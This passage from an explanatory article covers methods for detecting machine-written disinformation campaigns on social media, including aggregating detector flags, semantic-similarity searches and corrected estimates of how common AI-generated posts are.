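Grimme tested the method by having GPT write messages and inserting them into streams of real posts. A RoBERTa-based detector worked best for the first step, and the full system recovered clear patterns from the artificial campaigns.

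The combination can make a poor detector useful. Suppose one flags 30% of machine posts and 10% of human posts, so that nobody could rely on its verdict about a single post. In the town with the new bus lane, residents write 100 posts a day about buses. If the firm publishes its 300 posts on one day, the detector should flag about 10 posts by residents and 90 by the firm, or 100 in total. If people had written all 400 posts, it should have flagged about 40, with a standard deviation of

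√(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6

The actual number is 10 standard deviations higher than expected, which chance can't plausibly explain. Grouping the posts by topic and day revealed this excess, which grouping by user would have missed because each of the 300 accounts posted only once.

The choice of period matters too. If the firm published 10 posts a day for 30 days, the detector would flag about 13 posts a day instead of the 11 expected from human posts alone, an excess of only 0.6 standard deviations. Over the month, it would flag about 390 instead of 330, an excess of 3.5 standard deviations. That would be convincing if the investigator had chosen the topic and the month in advance. But a program that checked 10,000 groups would find about two with an excess that large by chance.

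Even a convincing excess doesn't prove deceit, since the members of a residents' association might all have used a chatbot.

Other methods compare messages with one another and don't depend on whether a machine wrote them. *TeleTwin* (2026) tested several on a simulation of Telegram, a messaging platform with public channels. The researchers had planted campaigns in the simulation. Searching for channels that posted at nearly the same time was no better than guessing when a campaign's posts were further apart. Searching for shared wording still worked fairly well for stories with distinctive names, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but less well for general messages and small campaigns.

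Comparing posts by meaning worked best. A program turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so "The 14 is four minutes faster" and "My bus gets to the station sooner now" get similar lists although they share few words. This method could find 80% of a busy campaign's channels while flagging at most 0.3% of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 ordinary channels and 20 from such a campaign, it would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag up to 30, a short enough list for a person to check.

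The method worked much less well on campaigns that posted little. An investigator could lower the threshold to find them, but the program would then wrongly flag some political communities more than others. This is probably because members of a political community often sincerely repeat the same message. *TeleTwin* included only a few channels from some of these communities, so the size of the difference in wrong flags is uncertain.

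Both studies had to make their own campaigns. Pohl, Assenmacher and colleagues explain in *Artificial Social Media Campaign Creation for Benchmarking and Challenging Detection Approaches* that platforms restrict the sharing of their data, so researchers have few real campaigns to test methods on. Researchers know exactly which posts belong to an artificial campaign, but those posts may differ from a real operator's. Neither the artificial campaigns nor the detectors in Grimme's study show how well the approach would work on posts from a private, fine-tuned model. If detectors flagged that model's posts no more often than human ones, adding up the flags would not help.

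### What the 2024 election data show

Grimme also applied the system to posts about the 2024 American presidential election. It detected a growing amount of AI-generated content, and coordinated activity among users, during particular periods and around emerging topics.

This is reasonable evidence that posts resembling machine text became more common and that they were not spread evenly. It also gives investigators a list of groups to examine. But nobody knows which of these posts a machine wrote, so the detector's errors can't be counted as they could with the artificial campaigns.

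The findings also have innocent explanations. More people were using chatbots in 2024, including campaign volunteers and ordinary supporters who wanted help with wording. A televised debate makes thousands of people post about the same subject within minutes, and some will copy a party's suggested message. To show that a group of posts came from a covert operation, an investigator would need other evidence, such as payments, shared control of the accounts or a provider's records.

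### How common is machine-written disinformation?

According to Icard and colleagues, Hanley and Durumeric (2024) found a sharp rise in machine-written news after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, especially on misinformation sites and other low-credibility sites.

Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond speculation*, studied social media posts, in many languages, that matched claims professional fact-checkers had examined. They had about 25,000 posts for each year from 2021 to 2023. They trained two detectors on different data and flagged a post only if one gave 100% confidence that a machine had written it and the other gave more than 0%. The flagged share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023.

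A flagged share is not the same as the share that machines wrote, because it includes human posts flagged by mistake and leaves out machine posts that the detectors missed. If machines wrote a share π of the posts, then

flagged share = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

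With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimate for 2023 is

(1.85% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) ≈ 1%

so nearly half the apparent machine text disappears. The correct rates for these posts are unknown, but Macko and colleagues measured their method on several collections of texts with known authors. The next table applies the correction with those rates.

| Source of the rates | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Estimate for 2021 | Estimate for 2023 |
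|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed for illustration | 1% | 90% | Below zero | 1.0% |
| News articles | 0.93% | 74.4% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Social media posts | 1.08% | 49.9% | Below zero | 1.6% |
| Texts from 29 sources | 0.25% | 51.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Mixture of older collections | 4.76% | 69.2% | Below zero | Below zero |

A share can't be below zero, so such a result means the assumed false-positive rate is too high for these posts. As long as the method flags machine posts more often than human ones, its false-positive rate on the 2021 posts can't have exceeded 0.93%. If the rate was close to that and stayed the same, machines wrote between 1% and 2% of the 2023 posts, depending on how many machine posts the method missed.

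Macko and colleagues were more confident. In their tests, at least 93% of flagged texts were machine-written, so they concluded that machines had written or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts. But the tests contained a far higher share of machine text than the posts, which raises precision, the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. At the rates in the table's last row, precision is 94% when half the texts are machine-written but only about 21% when 1.85% are.

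The rise in flagged posts is more reliable than the level. The increase was roughly 230 posts a year, too many to be chance, and it occurred when chatbots came into wide use. It would be misleading only if human posts had also come to score as more machine-like on these detectors. The researchers also used the rise in each detector's average score to estimate the minimum share of 2023 posts written by machines, but this estimate was much less precise. It was 1.5% with one detector and 15% with the other.

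The researchers' comparisons between groups are also uncertain. They flagged 4.7% of Polish posts and 4.2% of French ones, well above the average, but detectors make more mistakes in some languages than in others. One of the two detectors was so unreliable in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian that the researchers ignored its confident flags in those languages. They flagged 1.36% of posts rated false and 0.76% of those rated true, but the second figure represents only about six posts.

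The study's newest figures show that the flagged share of posts on X about the 2024 American election rose from 0.44% in January to 2.39% in November. Adjusted with the illustrative rates, the November figure becomes about 1.6% and the January figure falls below zero. Grimme also found a rise during the same election, but neither study shows how much of it was propaganda.

Machine text has become more common elsewhere too. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite a study that found a substantial increase on social media since 2022. Desai and colleagues cite a figure of 31% for web text, which is far higher than any of the figures for disinformation. This difference doesn't mean that propagandists use AI less than other people do, because the 31% figure is more recent and concerns web pages, which are usually longer and easier to classify than posts.

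### Campaigns that nobody has caught

Every campaign described here is one that somebody noticed. CopyCop published its instructions, the Russian operators described their work to ChatGPT, and the reporter from The Wire by Acutus wrote to someone who checked whether he existed. A more careful operation might do none of these things, so the known cases can't show whether most campaigns are careless or only most of those that investigators find.

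The prevalence estimates have a similar limitation. Macko and colleagues' main collection contains only posts related to claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, usually because the claims were spreading widely or looked suspicious. A campaign of accurate but one-sided posts, like those about the number 14 bus, would barely appear in it.

The correction also can't recover machine posts that a detector can't distinguish from human ones. In the experiment by Dawkins and colleagues, GPTZero flagged 0.5% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's posts and 1% of human ones. On a platform with no machine posts, it would flag 1% of posts. If the fine-tuned model wrote 5% of the posts, the flagged share would fall to 0.975%.
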